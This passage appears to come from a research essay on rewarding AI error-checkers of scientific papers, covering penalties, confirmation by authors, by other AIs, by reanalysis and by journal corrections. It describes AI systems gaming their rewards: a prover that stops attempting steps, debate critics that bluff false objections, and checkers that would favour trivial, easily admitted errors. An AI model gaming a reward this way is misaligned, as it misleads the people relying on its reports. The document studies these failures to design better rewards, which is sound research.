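Penalties can stop a critic from reporting anything. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a model to prove theorems using only a penalty for each failed step. In all three runs its success rate fell to almost zero, because the easiest way to avoid a failed step is not to attempt one. An AI that looks for errors could likewise stop reporting them if confirmed reports are so rare early in training that it receives only penalties. The developer could begin with papers known to contain errors, so that some reports earn a reward. Removing the penalty instead would encourage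 the bluffing that critics learned in debate training, where false objections were not penalized.

### Who confirms a report

The people who made a mistake often understand the work best, but if they decide whether it is a mistake, the AI is again rewarded for gaining approval. It would get the most reward for reporting slips that authors readily admit, such as countries missing from a spreadsheet, and the least for challenging an assumption their careers depend on.

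ERROR avoids part of this problem by having its own staff judge how serious each error is. But it is harder to agree on how serious an error is than on whether it is an error. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that their spreadsheet was wrong but not that this undermined their conclusion. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the AI checker and the human reviewers often disagreed even though neither was defending their own work. The AI called 76 of the confirmed mistakes substantive and the humans 86, but they agreed on only 62. *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, a blog post on a similar scheme for machine learning, warns that the scheme could fail because checkers and authors cannot agree on what counts as a flaw.

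The developer has to consider how serious each error is, because if every confirmed report earned the same reward, an AI would do best by reporting typos. A rule fixed in advance can replace some of the judgement this requires. For example, the reward could depend on how much correcting the error changes the paper's main estimate.

#### Confirmation by another AI

An AI can confirm reported errors quickly and cheaply, but its false alarms become part of the reward. Li and Shi tested this with a small customer-service agent that lost reward for breaking procedural rules. A fixed program detected violations in one version, and a copy of the agent's own model did in another. The copy caught every violation the program caught, but about 6% of its flags were false alarms.

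| What detected violations | Violations per attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 0.38 | 33% |
| Copy of the model, changing with the agent | 0.94 | 0% |
| Copy of the model, frozen | 0.93 | 0% |

The model was useless as a reward despite its apparently excellent accuracy. Li and Shi attribute this to its false alarms, because freezing the copy made no difference. But the experiment was small. The 33% average and its spread match what one completely successful run and two complete failures would produce, so the agent did not reliably learn its job even with the program. The 6% is therefore not a general limit on how many false alarms training can tolerate.

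In a separate test on airline customer service, a model's criticisms were much better than a set of fixed rules at predicting which attempts would fail. Yet an agent trained on those criticisms ended with no reward, while one trained only on task completion improved steadily. A developer might therefore use an AI critic to choose which reports to check, but base the reward on something more reliable.

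#### Independent reanalysis and replication

The best person to confirm a suspected calculation error is an analyst who has the data and no stake in the result. The developer can give the analyst the published calculation and the AI's version without revealing which is which. This can take days or weeks, and it would have settled Herndon's objection without Reinhart and Rogoff's agreement. But they had to supply their data, which many authors can't or won't do.

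Checking every paper at ERROR's basic fee of 1,000 francs would be too expensive for a training run that needs thousands of rewards. The judging lottery in Hanson's proposal would help here too, because checking one report in fifty would cut the average cost to 20 francs a report.

Reanalysis can't show whether the data themselves were misleading. Checking that requires repeating the experiment, which takes longer. Replication is a poor test of whether a particular calculation contained an error, because a finding may replicate even though the original paper's statistics were wrong. It is a better test of a report that a result is too good to be true.

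#### Payment after a correction

A developer could instead wait until a journal publishes a correction or retraction. This costs almost nothing, and authors seldom correct a paper that was right. Researchers have already built test sets this way. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* uses errors that led to corrections or retractions, and its creators checked them with the papers' authors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers that their authors corrected, and suggests using such data as a training reward. Even with eight attempts at each paper, its checkers missed about 40% of the known errors and reported several other errors per paper that matched no correction.

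The weakness of the method is that it scores all those unmatched reports alike, whether they are false alarms or point to real errors that nobody has corrected. Journals are also slow to retract papers. ERROR cites a report in the *BMJ* by researchers who warned journals in 2019 about serious concerns over 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, journals had retracted only 22. Some of the warnings may not have warranted a retraction, but if most did, a reward based on retractions would have missed most of the correct reports.

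Delay also changes which reports are worth making. If a correct report has only a chance r of leading to a correction before the deadline, and a false alarm always costs C, the AI gains by reporting when p is above

C/(rV + C)

With V and C equal, the threshold is 50% if every real error leads to a correction and 89% if one in eight does. Multiplying V by eight would restore the threshold on average, but the chance of a correction differs from case to case. Authors are quickest to correct the errors that embarrass them least, so the AI would still earn more for reporting small, undisputed errors than for challenging the field's main assumptions. A correction can therefore be one way to confirm a report, but the lack of one should not count as a false alarm.

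#### Confirming an anomaly

A developer can reward an AI for showing that an anomaly is real before anyone can explain it. Simon Newcomb confirmed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1882, 33 years before Einstein explained it. Before a new measurement, the AI would have to state what result it expects and how far that is from the accepted theory's prediction. The developer would record the experts' probability for the same result and reward the AI for how much its forecast improves on theirs, so that it earns nothing for reporting what everybody already expects.

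The new measurement should use different equipment. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos, very light particles, seemed to travel slightly faster than light. The same team repeated the experiment with a modified beam and got the same result. In 2012 they found a badly connected cable in their timing system, and a separate detector in the same laboratory did not find neutrinos travelling faster than light. An AI paid for reporting the anomaly after the first repetition would have been rewarded for a false result.
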